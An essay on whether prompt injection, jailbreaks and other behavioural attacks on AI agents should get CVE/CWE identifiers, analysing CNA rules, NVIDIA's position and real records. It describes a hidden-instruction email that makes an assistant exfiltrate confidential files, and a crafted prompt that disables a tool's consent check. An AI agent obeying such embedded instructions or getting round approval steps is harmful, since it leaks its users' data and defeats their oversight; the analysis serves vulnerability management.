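# Whether Behavioural Attacks on AI Agents Belong in CVE and CWE or in a Separate Catalogue

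## CVE, CWE and attacks on an agent's behaviour

Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) and the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) are the two public lists that security teams use to name software flaws. Each CVE record numbers a single vulnerability in one or more products, while each CWE entry numbers a kind of mistake, or weakness, that can lead to vulnerabilities. Both lists developed around faults in code, which a programmer can usually trace to specific lines and a patch can remove.

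AI agents have brought attacks that fit CVE and CWE poorly. An agent is a language model connected to tools, data and permissions, so that it can act as well as answer. In a behavioural attack, an attacker gives the agent input that makes it act against the wishes of its operator or user. The attack doesn't need a conventional bug, and the same text may work on many products, without a specific faulty version or a patch to install. Security specialists disagree about whether CVE and CWE can already record such attacks, whether they need additions, or whether the attacks should have their own identifiers.

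### What the existing systems do

Before CVE began in 1999, security vendors had no common names for flaws. Comparing the output of two vendors' scanners, or relating an intrusion alarm to a scan result, took a great deal of work, according to the CVE Program's *25th Anniversary Report* (2024). CVE started as a research project at MITRE, a US non-profit that runs federally funded research centres. It produced 321 records in its first year, each with an identifier, a brief description and a reference to further information. The programme still describes its value as letting two people or tools refer to a vulnerability and "know they are talking about the same thing".

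CVE entries are very useful to automated tools. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020) describes a scanner that finds a web server running Apache version 2.2.31. A simple lookup links that version to CVE-2017-9788, and the owner can upgrade without knowing how the flaw works. The lookup uses product names and version numbers, so it can't find a flaw that has neither.

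Until 2016, MITRE assigned nearly all CVE identifiers itself. CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs), organisations authorised to assign identifiers within a stated scope, have since taken over most of the work. There were 408 CNAs by the end of September 2024. Many are suppliers that assign identifiers to flaws in their own products, and others are research firms, bug bounty companies or national response teams. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) require a record to name at least one affected product, give the type or cause of the flaw and include a public reference. The CNA whose scope fits best, often the supplier, gets the first chance to assign an identifier.

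A CVE record should cite a CWE entry to identify the vulnerability's cause. CWE is a hierarchy, which *SEEK* (Gadey, Tohn and colleagues, 2026) describes as running from broad "pillars" through classes and bases to variants specific to a particular technology. An entry may describe the weakness's consequences, give examples and advise on prevention.

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates severity from 0 to 10. FIRST, an international forum of incident response teams, maintains it separately from CVE. In version 3.1, an analyst answers eight questions to produce a base score. Four cover how easily an attacker can exploit the flaw, one covers whether the damage can spread beyond the vulnerable component, and three cover how much confidentiality, integrity and availability the victim loses. The base score reflects a reasonable worst case. As Spring and colleagues point out, organisations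 are not supposed to set their priorities by it alone, though many rely heavily on it.

The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), run by the standards agency NIST, takes in CVE records and adds details such as severity scores and lists of affected products. It only accepts vulnerabilities that have a CVE number. This matters legally as well as technically, because when US government rules require federal agencies to patch all "known" vulnerabilities, readers usually take "known" to mean "in the NVD". NIST has had trouble keeping up with CVE submissions, which rose 263% between 2020 and 2025 (NIST, 2026). Since 15 April 2026, it has added details only to records that meet its priority criteria and has listed the rest without them.

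### One weakness, many vulnerabilities

SQL injection shows how CWE and CVE differ. Suppose a web shop inserts whatever a customer enters as their name into a query written in SQL, the language most databases use. An attacker can enter SQL instead of a name, and the database will run it as part of the query, which may return the shop's whole customer table. The general mistake has one CWE number, CWE-89. If two firms' shop software contains the mistake but shares no code, each product should get its own CVE number, and both CVE records can cite CWE-89. Five hundred shops running the same faulty version of one product need no further numbers, since a scanner can match them all to that product's CVE record.

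An instance is one occurrence of a weakness in a particular product or deployment. CVE assigns identifiers to instances at the product level, CWE assigns them to types of weakness, and a company's asset records cover individual machines. Neither CVE nor CWE assigns identifiers to the string an attacker typed or the theft that followed.

### An email assistant and a hidden instruction

Suppose an office worker uses an assistant that can read her inbox, open her files and send mail. She asks it to summarise the morning's messages. One message, from a stranger, contains a line in white type on a white background instructing any AI system that handles it to find the files marked confidential and forward them to an outside address. The assistant's software combines her request and the text of the messages into a single prompt, the block of text the model works from. The model's output calls the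 file search and then the send function, and the files leave the company, while she sees an ordinary summary. Both functions work as their programmers intended.

This is prompt injection, in which a model takes untrusted text as an instruction. It is indirect because the text arrived in content the agent was reading. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C traces the problem to how language models work. A model predicts the next token, a small piece of text, from all the text so far, and nothing inside it separates data from instructions. A database can keep the two apart if the programmer uses parameterised queries, which send the customer's text separately from the command, but current models have no equivalent.

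A jailbreak is input that gets a model to do what its makers trained or configured it to refuse. The attacker is usually the user. For example, it would be a jailbreak if the office worker herself coaxed the assistant into drafting a fraudulent invoice it was configured to refuse.

Somebody who wanted to record the forwarded files under a number would have to choose what the number stood for. There are at least six candidates:

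- The wording of the hidden line. A filter could search for it, but an attacker can rephrase the line without limit, and each new phrasing would escape the old number.
- The technique of hiding instructions in an email. This is an attack class, a family of attacks that share a method, and it takes in assistants from every supplier.
- The model that followed the line. Other applications built on the same model may behave in the same way, or may not, depending on what surrounds it.
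- The application, which put a stranger's text into the prompt and left the send function within reach. It has a name and a supplier, and perhaps a version.
- The permission that let the assistant open confidential files and send mail outside the company. The supplier may have set it by default, or the company's administrator may have chosen it. Spring and colleagues give misconfigured file permissions as a common example of a real vulnerability that never receives a CVE number.
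- The incident itself, on one morning at one company.

Each choice also determines what counts as a recurrence. If a second company loses files to the same email through a competing vendor's assistant, the wording and technique are the same, but the application and incident are different.

### The 2023 exchange

The public argument goes back to an August 2023 post on the website of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which sponsors the CVE Program. In *Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception*, Lai and Spring told AI engineers that they "must institute vulnerability identifiers like" CVE IDs. They reasoned that AI is a type of software, so its makers should start with the security practices that other software makers already follow. The post groups identifiers with memory-safe programming languages and inventories of software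 components, as basic practices that AI developers had neglected. Lai and Spring acknowledged that some problems specific to AI would remain. Their example was input that makes an image classifier mislabel an image, which they considered close in concept to CWE-20, improper input validation, but different in practice. They did not discuss prompt injection. Because they asked for identifiers "like" CVE IDs, a new catalogue with its own numbers would also meet their requirement as written.

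Spring had considered a similar question in a 2020 paper, a thought experiment about giving CVE numbers to flaws in machine learning. The test case was the known problem that an attacker can cause misclassification in classifiers trained by gradient descent, a standard training method. Spring and colleagues went through the CNA rules of the time clause by clause and concluded that the problem qualified for a CVE number. Several analysts at their own institution, the CERT Coordination Center, still preferred to treat it as a category, such as a CWE entry. They objected that no vendor owns gradient descent, and that many organisations require themselves to fix anything with a CVE number promptly, but nobody had a fix for this problem. Spring and colleagues recommended neither course.

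StackAware's *How should we track AI vulnerabilities?*, a podcast episode from the same year as the CISA post, called the agency's advice "a pretty bad recommendation". It argued that CVE already produces a lot of noise and that extending it to AI systems would make matters worse because they are non-deterministic.

Later events at the NVD have strengthened the complaint about noise, but it is an argument against adding entries to any catalogue. Splitting entries between two catalogues doesn't reduce what a security team has to read unless the second is easier to ignore, in which case it is unclear why anyone should keep it. Non-determinism is a more specific difficulty because it makes flaws hard to confirm and close. The same email may succed one day and fail the next, so a supplier who cannot reproduce a report doesn't know whether it was wrong, and can't tell from one quiet test whether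 a fix worked. This seems a weaker reason for refusing flaws an identifier, since conventional software also has intermittent faults, such as those that depend on the exact timing of two operations, and many of them have CVE records.

Under the CVE Program's current rules, a CNA may not decide whether to assign a CVE number solely on the ground that the technology is AI. This rule does not define which AI behaviours are vulnerabilities. In October 2025, the CVE Board (2025) was still discussing a draft playbook on that subject, whose topics included prompt injection.

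### The options

One position is to keep using CVE, but only for applications and the software frameworks that run models. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* draws an analogy with SQL injection. When an attacker extracts data from a database through a poorly secured website, the database has worked as designed and the flaw is in the website. NVIDIA argues that a CVE number for a model would only restate that models in general are vulnerable to known families of attack, and would not help anyone find or fix a flaw. It allows one narrow exception, for a model that someone has deliberately poisoned in training to give it a backdoor. The working group behind the CVE playbook leaned toward the same view, stressing that most issues arise in applications of models rather than in the models themselves.

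Records of this kind already exist. GCVE's *CWE 1427*, a vulnerability database's page for the CWE entry on prompt injection, includes one for GitLab, a software development platform. An attacker could use prompt injection to extract the contents of a private GitLab issue, and the record lists the affected versions like any other CVE record. The email assistant's supplier would get a CVE number and might respond by making the assistant ask before it sends anything outside the company. NVIDIA's analogy works well for responsibility but less well for repair, because the website's programmer can remove SQL injection altogether with parameterised queries, while David C doubts that anyone will ever fully mitigate prompt injection in that way. The assistant's supplier can limit what hidden instructions achieve, but the assistant may still follow some of them.

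Others would widen the existing systems. An AI working group takes proposals for new CWE entries from the community, and Cisco describes the first results, including CWE-1426, which covers failure to validate a generative model's output. For CVE, specialist firms can become CNAs. HiddenLayer's *Underscoring commitment to elevating Security for AI standards* announced that the AI security company had become one. In the email case, a specialist could supply the judgement about models that an office software maker may lack, and a CWE entry could name the mistake common to all such assistants. But CWE would still describe the builder's mistake, so tracking the attacker's method requires a different kind of entry.

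A separate catalogue could be organised around the method from the start, or around whatever else its founders chose. *Establishing Minimum Elements for Effective Vulnerability Management in AI Software* (2024) proposes an AI vulnerability database with its own reporting formats, severity scores and classes of weakness, on the ground that AI systems change over time and do not behave deterministically. The database would also cover biased training data, which few security teams would now report as a vulnerability. The drawback of a separate catalogue is a second set of identifiers under another authority's rules. Scanners and patching policies that rely on CVE numbers would need some link to those identifiers before they could use them.

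Such links are possible, so the approaches could be combined, with a CVE number for the assistant, a CWE entry for the cause, and a further identifier, pointing to both, for the attack class. The CERT Coordination Center has long worked in roughly this way. It publishes vulnerability notes under its own numbers, and some cover several CVE records while some describe problems outside CVE's scope. The gradient descent problem has a note, VU#425163, but had no CVE number when Spring and colleagues wrote their paper.

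The choice between CVE and a separate catalogue therefore combines several decisions that can be made separately. The first is whether the assistant's behaviour was a vulnerability at all, since CVE defines a vulnerability as an instance of a weakness in a product, and the product ran as built. If it was, someone must decide how many vulnerabilities to count, because the same email might fool ten assistants on three models. Someone must also decide what to list under affected and fixed versions, and what evidence would allow the company to mark the flaw as resolved. CWE may or may not describe the cause well enough, and the severity depends heavily on which files the assistant could open. Some organisation must have the authority to issue the number, and some tool or team must have a use for it. A supplier could consistently want a CVE number for the assistant and a new CWE entry for the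 cause, distrust the CVSS score, and see no need for another numbering authority.

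## When an agent's behaviour counts as a vulnerability

A CNA has to decide that the email assistant's mistake is a vulnerability before anyone can give it a CVE number. Under the CVE Program's definition, a product has a vulnerability when it contains at least one weakness that an attacker can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. The definition also describes a vulnerability as "a set of conditions or behaviors" that allows a violation of "an explicit or implicit security policy".

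It is unclear how the two halves fit together. If the second is an alternative to the first, behaviour that breaks a policy could be a vulnerability even when nobody can identify an underlying weakness. If it only explains the first, a CNA always needs a weakness, a product and some harm. Other parts of the rules support the looser reading, since their examples of a security impact end with "or another violation of security policy". The choice matters for jailbreaks, but it makes no difference for most attacks on agents, because an agent that breaks a policy usually also leaks or damages something.

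The rules also leave much to the CNA's judgement. Nearly all the rules for deciding whether a vulnerability exists use "should", which is a recommendation, or "may", which gives the CNA a free choice, rather than the binding "must". A CNA that can't reach a clear decision after a reasonable effort should lean towards assigning a number, so that people can at least discuss what the rules call a "Vulnerability-like" issue.

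### The email assistant under the definition

The weakness is the easiest element to find because CWE already has an entry for prompt injection, CWE-1427. The assistant is a product if its supplier offers it to the public. A CNA should not assign a CVE number to an agent that a company builds for its own staff, however badly a hidden instruction affects its behaviour, because the agent was never publicly available. An assistant that exists only as an online service can have a CVE record, tagged as exclusively hosted. No rule excludes a file of model weights, which may have a supplier, a name and a version number.

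A stranger can exploit the assistant by sending one message. The attack may fail on some days, but the CVE Program asks only for "reasonable evidence" that a vulnerability exists and sets no minimum success rate. It discourages assigning CVE numbers to remote possibilities. In pilot guidance, the Program advises against assignment when untrusted input could reach an installation only in an unsupported setup, or in one without meaningful real-world security relevance. An email assistant is meant to read mail from strangers, so its supplier can't use this advice to argue against assignment. The attack also caused clear harm, because confidential files left the company.

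The existence of a policy is harder to establish. The supplier probably never wrote down that strangers may not direct the assistant. But the office worker assumes this, as would almost anyone who bought the product, and an implicit policy can hardly be more than a shared assumption. The supplier might reply that its documentation warns customers that the assistant sometimes follows instructions in the messages it reads.

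Such a warning matters somewhat under the rules on insecure default settings. A CNA should treat a default as a vulnerability if it enables direct exploitation, or if it leads to surprising security behaviour that the supplier has documented poorly or not at all. The CNA may decide otherwise when the default is both consistently well documented and widely known. Suppose the assistant is allowed by default to send mail outside the company without asking. That default enables direct exploitation, and a line in the manual does not make it widely known. Suppliers can more easily argue that it is widely known as prompt injection becomes better known.

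Now suppose that the supplier shipped the assistant with a confirmation step and a second company's administrator turned it off. A CNA should not treat a well-documented or commonly understood change by an authorised user as a vulnerability, so this would be a deployment flaw. An attacker could therefore use the same email to steal the same files through the same model at both companies, but only the first company's assistant would qualify for a CVE number.

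### The rules from 4.0 to 4.2.0

The current edition of the rules, 4.2.0, took effect on 25 August 2026. Version 4.0, from May 2024, had made assignment "technology-neutral". Notes from a workshop for CNAs that October summed up the consequence as "Open season on cloud! And AI! Anything!" (CVE Program, 2024). The rule is more modest than that, since a CNA can neither reject nor accept a report merely because the product contains a language model.

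The changes in version 4.1.0, from May 2025, included a recommendation that CNAs explain complicated decisions and clearer rules on products that suppliers no longer support. The August 2026 edition made more changes relevant to agents. It also renumbered several rules, so older discussions of CVE and AI often cite numbers that now refer to different rules.

| Subject | Rule in 4.0 | Rule in 4.2.0 | Current position |
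|---|---|---|---|
| Type of technology | 4.2.3 | 4.2.3 | Must not be the sole basis for a decision |
| Insecure default settings | 4.1.4 | 4.1.3 | Should count, with a new allowance for well-known defaults |
| Bypassing a detector | 4.1.7 | 4.1.6 | Should not normally count; exceptions reworded |
| General-purpose malicious code | 4.1.8 | 4.1.7 | Must not count |
| Products modified to be malicious | 4.1.9 | 4.1.8 | May count |
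| Changes over time | 4.1.13 | 4.1.13 | May create new vulnerabilities or new types |

The rule on bypassing detectors is the most likely to decide a report about prompt injection, because many defences are filters that try to recognise hostile text. In the 4.1.0 edition of the CVE Program's *CNA Operational Rules*, bypassing a detector did not normally count as a vulnerability. The example of an exception was a product that "explicitly claims to detect a specific pattern and fails to do so". The 2026 wording also covers "exploit mitigation techniques", and describes such techniques as "inherently imperfect". It replaces the example about explicit claims with two others, a technique that is "fundamentally ineffective" and a specific vulnerability in a technique's implementation.

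Suppose the supplier of the email assistant advertises a filter that catches instructions in white text on a white background, and the stranger's message gets through. Under the old wording, the broken claim would have been enough. A reporter today would do better to show that the filter hardly ever works, or that it has a particular fault, such as examining only the first page of a long message. This change seems sensible for filters that nobody expects to be perfect, because otherwise every new phrasing could justify another record. Claims still matter, though, because the exceptions are only examples and the rules still list the violation of a security "policy or claim" among the matters on which a CNA must use its judgement.

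### NVIDIA's argument

NVIDIA set out its case for keeping CVE numbers off models in 2025. The argument comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

1. When an attack on a model succeeds, the model is still performing inference (turning inputs into outputs) as designed.
2. Any model with unrestricted access is open to the same families of attack.
3. A CVE number should help users to identify and fix a discrete problem.
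4. So CVE numbers belong to the applications and frameworks around a model, where somebody can control access or apply a patch.

NVIDIA sets two tests for any proposed CVE record. The first is whether the model has failed at its intended function in a way that violates a security property. The second is whether the issue is unique to that model, so that a CVE number would help users find and repair it. NVIDIA expects the answer to both to be no in almost all cases.

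NVIDIA then goes through the main kinds of attack. An attacker who copies a model by sending it thousands of queries is exploiting a service that allows unlimited access or returns too much detail, such as the raw scores behind each answer. When a model reveals personal data from its training set, the remedy is to monitor queries or add other protections around the system. Malicious code that runs while a program loads a model indicates an unsafe file format, and any CVE number should go to the framework that reads the format. For jailbreaks and other adversarial inputs, NVIDIA places the failure in an application that "does not detect or bound adversarial queries".

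The earlier comparison was with blind SQL injection, in which the attacker never sees the stolen data directly. The attacker sends a long series of crafted queries and learns one bit from each, perhaps from whether a page loads normally, even though the database answers every query correctly.

NVIDIA makes an exception for poisoned models, where an attacker has slipped malicious examples into the training data and the finished model behaves normally until a hidden trigger appears in its input. It accepts that a CVE number may be useful for these models, though it would rather handle many such incidents by checking where data and models come from.

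### Working as designed

Showing that a model works as designed is not enough to support NVIDIA's position. An insecure default setting also works as designed, and a CNA should still normally record it. The CVE Program's examples of changes over time include CVE-2004-2761, which concerns MD5, an algorithm that programs used to check that nobody had altered a file or certificate. MD5 still computes what its designer specified, but according to the rules, it became a vulnerability because advances in computing power made it insecure. Another example is a record about a plain-text protocol, whose design also stayed the same while people stopped regarding it as safe to send data unencrypted.

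NVIDIA also paraphrases the definition in a way that helps its case, describing a vulnerability as a weakness that violates a confidentiality, integrity or availability "guarantee". Suppliers give guarantees, so under this wording a supplier that promised nothing could never have a vulnerable model. The CVE definition instead requires a negative impact and allows the violated policy to be implicit, so what users reasonably rely on counts even if nobody promised it.

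The exception for poisoned models creates another difficulty. A model with a backdoor performs inference as it was trained to, just as a clean one does. NVIDIA treats it differently because the poisoned weights are "a discrete, trackable artifact". That is a good reason, but it is unrelated to whether the model works as designed, and by giving it NVIDIA concedes that a file of weights can be an affected product. The CVE rules already permit records for products that someone has modified to become malicious, and they include backdoors among the examples.

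The database comparison is strongest for a model whose supplier makes no claims about hostile instructions, because nobody expects a database to detect that a query came from a thief. Some suppliers, however, train their models to disregard instructions in the documents they read, and advertise the result. Resistance is then part of the design, so a model that obeys an instruction hidden in an email has failed to work as its makers intended.

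Whether that failure is a vulnerability depends on what the supplier claimed. "More resistant than our last model" is too vague for a CNA to enforce, since such a model can still fail often. "Ignores instructions in email" is a definite claim, and one successful attack contradicts it. But a CNA could reasonably class the training as an inherently imperfect mitigation, in which case the 2026 rule would exclude the bypass unless the training proved fundamentally ineffective. A supplier that promises its agent "never sends mail outside the company without your approval" has a weaker case against a CVE record, because ordinary code can enforce that promise. If hidden text makes the agent send such a message without approval, the approval step has a specific fault, and the CNA should record it.

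This distinction complicates NVIDIA's allocation of blame. Under the CVE rules, an application's failure to detect a hostile query is usually not a vulnerability, but letting the model act on that query with too much authority often is. Moving the record from the model to the application therefore works only if the application lacked a limit that it should have had. A new phrasing that gets past a filter may end up with no CVE number for either the model or the application.

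### Shared susceptibility and the need for a fix

The CVE rules do not require a vulnerability to be unique to one product. Products that share vulnerable code can share a CVE number, and the rules even cover flaws in a function that no product can use securely. Those provisions concern counting, which comes after the CNA has found a vulnerability. If every model is susceptible to an attack, that affects how many numbers a CNA should issue, but it doesn't prove that no vulnerability exists.

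NVIDIA's argument is stronger when an attack works in much the same way on all models. A CVE record that named every model would be no use to someone deciding what to install or remove, and a general property of a technology is closer to what CWE describes. But models aren't equally susceptible to every attack. For example, one release of a model might read a sequence of invisible characters as text and obey it, while the previous release ignored them. A customer choosing between the two would want to know this, and a scanner could use a CVE record with affected versions to identify the vulnerable release. NVIDIA's phrase "almost all cases" leaves room for such a record, although poisoning is the only exception NVIDIA describes.

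The rules give little support to the demand that a CVE number should help users fix something. CNAs should assign numbers "whether or not a Fix is available", even for products whose suppliers no longer issue fixes. They should also disclose a vulnerability and assign a number when outsiders need to act or assess their own risk. For example, an office that learns that its assistant forwards files on a stranger's instructions can withdraw the assistant's access to those files without waiting for a patch that the supplier may never release.

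People also disagree more broadly about what CVE is for. According to notes published by the CVE Program (2026), Jerry Gamblin of the security firm Empirical Security argued at a CVE forum in July 2026 that the programme exists to solve a naming problem. Ray Carney of Tenable, which makes vulnerability scanners, said that a record establishes that a vulnerability exists, and that customers need other information to decide whether to deal with it first. On this view, an unfixable flaw deserves a name as much as any other. Zafran's *No CVE, No Problem* adds a practical reason for shared names, which is that defenders find it harder to write detections, devise mitigations or set repair deadlines if each researcher describes the same method of poisoning data differently. Zafran sells security products and has an interest in more complete records, but the difficulty it describes is the one that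 led to CVE's creation.

NVIDIA's worry about noise is still fair. Participants in the same forum reported backlogs in checking reports and publishing records, and a record stating only that "language models can be misled" would add to those backlogs without helping anyone decide what to do. This is a good argument about how the programme ought to develop, but under the present rules, a CNA that finds a public vulnerability within its scope should assign a number without first considering how useful the number will be.

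For many agents, the choice between model and application makes little practical difference. When one company trains the model, builds the assistant and sells them as a single service, the record will name the assistant as the product either way. The choice matters more for models that other companies download and build on, because a record for one company's application doesn't alert the others.

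### The AI Working Group and its playbook

The CVE Program has tried to settle these questions but had not finished by late 2025. Its first attempt was a workshop for Board members in North Carolina in spring 2024. They applied the draft of what became version 4.0 of the rules to examples of AI "vulnerabilities" (the quotation marks are in the minutes). They saw no reason why CNAs could not assign CVE numbers to vulnerabilities found in large language models (CVE Program, 2024). This is more permissive than NVIDIA's position, but it leaves open which behaviours are vulnerabilities.

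By August an informal group was meeting regularly, and the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Notes* (2024) list four topics on the group's agenda. Ordinary flaws in AI tools seemed straightforward. The group was less sure whether poor output could be a vulnerability, or whether a model trained on medical conditions could count as vulnerable when a customer used it for business decisions. It also didn't know how to record versions of services that change at least daily. One Board member asked whether the Board should have voted on the group's formation, and the Board asked for a charter.

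The group then surveyed its members on which cases they would give a CVE number. In January, the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Notes* (2025) described the results as "surprisingly mixed". The members had chosen to work on this very question, so the definition by itself must do little to produce agreement. Vocabulary was part of the problem, and the group set out to distinguish models from systems, architectures and parameters.

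A playbook for deciding AI cases followed slowly. The CVE Program (2025) expected the group to review a first draft in May 2025, together with a proposal to add AI tags to records. Mid-year minutes gave 7 July as the date for a first draft. On 1 October the group presented a draft to the CVE Board. It was meant for organisations that release products containing AI, and it covered prompt injection and flaws in how software loads model files. Board members asked for more precise guidance on telling a vulnerability from a weakness or an exploit, and supported adding worked case studies to the CVE website. They had not decided whether to publish a white paper or a blog post.

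The programme does not appear to have published the playbook since. The CVE Board minutes of 29 October 2025 don't mention the draft, though they record that people at a workshop for CNAs wanted deeper coverage of AI-related vulnerabilities. The notes of the July 2026 forum, which dealt with AI tools that find flaws in ordinary software, don't mention it either. The August 2026 rules list several other documents that a CNA may need to consult, but not the playbook. A CNA assessing a prompt injection report therefore has to rely on the general rules, its own judgement and the precedents in the CVE list.

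### What existing records blame

In the GitLab case, the fault lies in how the product handles text. GCVE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting* reproduces the record, CVE-2024-3303, which was published in February 2025. It covers GitLab's Enterprise Edition from version 16.0, with fixes in 17.6.5, 17.7.4 and 17.8.2. The record's title is the name of the CWE entry followed by "in GitLab", and its summary doesn't name the model. The case fits the definition of a vulnerability because it involves a product, a recognised weakness and a loss of confidentiality through the exposure of a private issue. The record is much less clear about what GitLab repaired. "Improper neutralization" suggests that proper neutralisation exists, as it does for SQL, but David C's account of how models read text gives good reason to doubt that it exists for prompts.

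A record for Amazon's Strands Agents Tools, a set of ready-made tools for people who build agents, describes a more concrete fault. One of the tools runs Python code on the computer that hosts the agent, after asking a human for consent. Another passes along several calls in one batch. In versions before 0.8.5, a crafted prompt could make the agent use the batch tool to forward a setting that turned off the Python tool's consent question. The attacker could then run any code on the host. The summary of CVE-2026-78379, in GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration*, opens with the same phrase about improper neutralisation of input used for prompting, while the title identifies the forwarding as the fault. The title is more helpful because a programmer can stop one tool from passing that setting to another, and the consent step will then hold even if the next crafted prompt completely manipulates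 the model.

CVE-2025-55284 is a similar case in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which runs commands on a developer's computer and normally asks first unless the command is on a list of safe ones. Before version 1.0.4 that list was too broad, so the agent could read a file and send its contents over the network without asking. The CVE record attributes the flaw to the list and mentions prompt injection only as a condition, since an attacker has to get untrusted text into the model's context to exploit the flaw reliably. Anthropic fixed the flaw by changing what the agent may do without asking, and the record doesn't show whether the model became harder to mislead.

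All three records are consistent with NVIDIA's conclusion, and the last two show how an application can fail to limit what a model can do. But none of the records shows that the model's behaviour played no part. A CNA needs a product, a version and a cause for its record, and these are far easier to identify for a faulty list of commands than for a model's tendency to follow strangers' instructions. Suppliers also have a commercial reason to report the part they have already fixed.

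The oldest of the AI cases fits the current rules less well. Proofpoint sells a service that scores incoming email and blocks what looks malicious. The service included the scores in the headers of delivered messages, where recipients could read them. According to CVE-2019-20634, an attacker who collected enough scores could train a copy of Proofpoint's classifier, study the copy, and write malicious emails that the real classifier would score favourably. The record gives a date, 8 September 2019, instead of an affected version number.

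Under the 2026 rule, evading an email filter should not count as a vulnerability, because it clearly amounts to bypassing an inherently imperfect detector. But a CNA could treat the visible scores as a specific vulnerability in how Proofpoint had built its filter, because the attacker would have had far less to copy without them and Proofpoint could remove them without retraining anything. NVIDIA would reach a similar result, since it regards overly detailed output as a fault in the application. The record will stand either way, because the CVE Program doesn't apply rule changes to existing assignments.

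### A jailbreak and a malicious skill file

In the jailbreak described earlier, the office worker coaxes her assistant into drafting a fraudulent invoice. The assistant is a product, and she has found a way around one of its restrictions. CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration* notes in its prompt injection entry that jailbreaking may have a different root cause, so that entry may not describe this weakness. The main obstacle to calling this a vulnerability is the lack of harm. She has obtained a document she could have typed herself, from an assistant she was entitled to use, and no data has leaked or changed.

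Arguing under the second half of the definition that the reporter violated the supplier's policy would stretch the term *security* policy considerably, because that policy restricts what the assistant writes. It would also cover every chatbot that swears or gives legal advice against its instructions. Under the current rules, a CNA should decline the report. The supplier's training of the assistant to refuse also looks like an imperfect mitigation, which counts against treating a way around it as a vulnerability.

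A jailbreak can count as a vulnerability if it makes the agent do something its user has no right to do. If a customer persuades a shop's service agent to show another customer's orders, the attack breaches confidentiality, and the likely fault is that the agent could read those orders while serving someone else. A CNA could record that fault as a vulnerability in the shop's software if the software is publicly available.

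A jailbreak's eligibility depends little on how dangerous it is. One that extracts usable instructions for a weapon could do more damage than all four flaws above, but the damage falls on people outside the system, and the definition concerns the security of the product and what it holds. The CVE Program could widen the definition. Under its rules, changing attitudes may create new types of vulnerability, and the programme must consider an update once a consensus forms around a "Vulnerability-like" issue. The working group's survey suggests that no such consensus existed in early 2025.

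A skill file is a set of written instructions, often with scripts, that a user installs so that an agent can do a particular task. One might be presented as a way to format expense reports but also contain an instruction to upload any passwords the agent finds. If its author intended the theft, the closest rule is that general-purpose malicious code must never be classed as a vulnerability. CVE assigns identifiers to flaws in products, and this file works as its author intended. Its instructions may be in plain English rather than a programming language, but the agent carries them out much as a computer runs a program, so it would be odd to count malware as a vulnerability because it is written in prose.

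A CNA has more freedom if the skill began as a legitimate product and an attacker later took over its author's account and added the line about passwords. The CNA may then assign a number to the altered releases, because they are versions of a product that someone modified to make it malicious. Users could search for that number and go back to a clean version. NVIDIA's exception for poisoned models rests on much the same idea. It also has the same limit, because a model built from the start to harm its users is closer to malware than to a product an attacker has tampered with.

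The agent that loaded the skill should be judged separately. If its supplier said that skills cannot read stored passwords without the user's approval, and this skill read them without it, the agent has a vulnerability, and the supplier should record it regardless of what happens to the file. If the user saw an accurate request for access to everything and agreed to it, the agent did what an authorised person told it to do, and a CVE record would have to be based on a different fault, perhaps a default that made full access the easiest choice.

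## How many identifiers one attack should get

A CNA that accepts the email assistant's behaviour as a vulnerability still has to decide how many CVE numbers to assign. The stranger's hidden line would get one number if the CNA counts techniques, and might get dozens if it counts products. If the CNA counts wordings, there is no limit, because the line can be reworded endlessly.

Ordinary software has a milder form of this granularity problem. *Suggestions for Simplifying the Common Vulnerability and Exposures (CVE) Counting Method* (2016), from HSSEDI, a research institute that MITRE runs for the US Department of Homeland Security, describes counting as deciding whether a report contains one vulnerability, several or none. A bad count can give one flaw two identifiers or assign one identifier to two flaws. In most software, the faulty lines of code suggest what to count as one vulnerability,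 but the email attack doesn't need any faulty code.

### How CVE counts

As late as March 2016, CVE counted flaws by type. HSSEDI defined a type as a combination of the attack's method and the mistake that made it possible, and two flaws of one type in the same version of a product shared a number. The CVE team also treated everything that one person disclosed within 48 hours as a single disclosure. HSSEDI suggested instead counting flaws separately when each could be fixed independently of the others. It hoped that simpler counting would let CVE issue numbers at a rate closer to that of disclosures.

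By January 2018, the CVE Program's *CVE Counting Rules* had adopted that test. Two flaws are independently fixable if the supplier could write a code fix for one and leave the other in place, even though it may well repair both in a single update. A common sign of independence is that the flaws affect different versions of the product.

The change affects how many identifiers an agent's flaws receive. Suppose an assistant obeys instructions hidden in emails, calendar invitations and shared documents. The old method would probably have assigned one identifier, since all three flaws are of the same type and in the same version. Under the present method, the answer depends on how the supplier built the product. If a single piece of code assembles every prompt and controls every action, one repair there could close all three routes, so one identifier is enough. If each route has its own connector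 with its own permissions, the supplier could repair the calendar connector and leave the email connector vulnerable, so there should be three identifiers.

The current rules, version 4.2.0, keep the counting provisions of version 4.0 unchanged. A CNA can apply them in this order:

1. Flaws that are independently fixable should get different numbers (rule 4.2.11).
2. If the CNA is uncertain whether two flaws are independently fixable, it should assign one number (4.2.12).
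3. If several products have a flaw because they share the vulnerable code, the CNA must not assign more than one number, and the products share it (4.2.13).
4. If the products don't share the vulnerable code, or the CNA is uncertain whether they do, it should assign different numbers (4.2.13).
5. If a product is vulnerable because it uses the functionality or specification of another product, the CNA has to ask whether a secure way of using it exists. If so, each known vulnerable implementation must have its own number. If not, one number must cover them all. If the CNA is uncertain, it should assign separate numbers (4.2.14).

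Doubt about fixes therefore leads to one number, while doubt about code leads to several. The CVE Program does not explain the difference, but a plausible reason is that doubt about fixes usually arises within one product, whose supplier will probably ship a single update anyway. Doubt about code arises between products, where a shared number could lead a customer to think that one supplier's patch had fixed another supplier's flaw.

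The rule on uncertain fixes also prevents each wording of an attack from getting its own CVE number. Suppose the assistant obeys both a curt instruction in white text and a polite one. The supplier could filter out both phrases, but that would block only those two strings. Nobody knows whether a real repair for the curt version would leave the polite one working, so the CNA should assign one number to both.

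A CNA can correct its count later by merging or splitting identifiers. When a fix turns out to be incomplete, the CNA may treat the remaining insecurity as a new vulnerability, and may either assign a new identifier or keep the old one. An assistant whose supplier repeatedly issues incomplete fixes could therefore end up with one record or several, depending on who assigns the identifiers.
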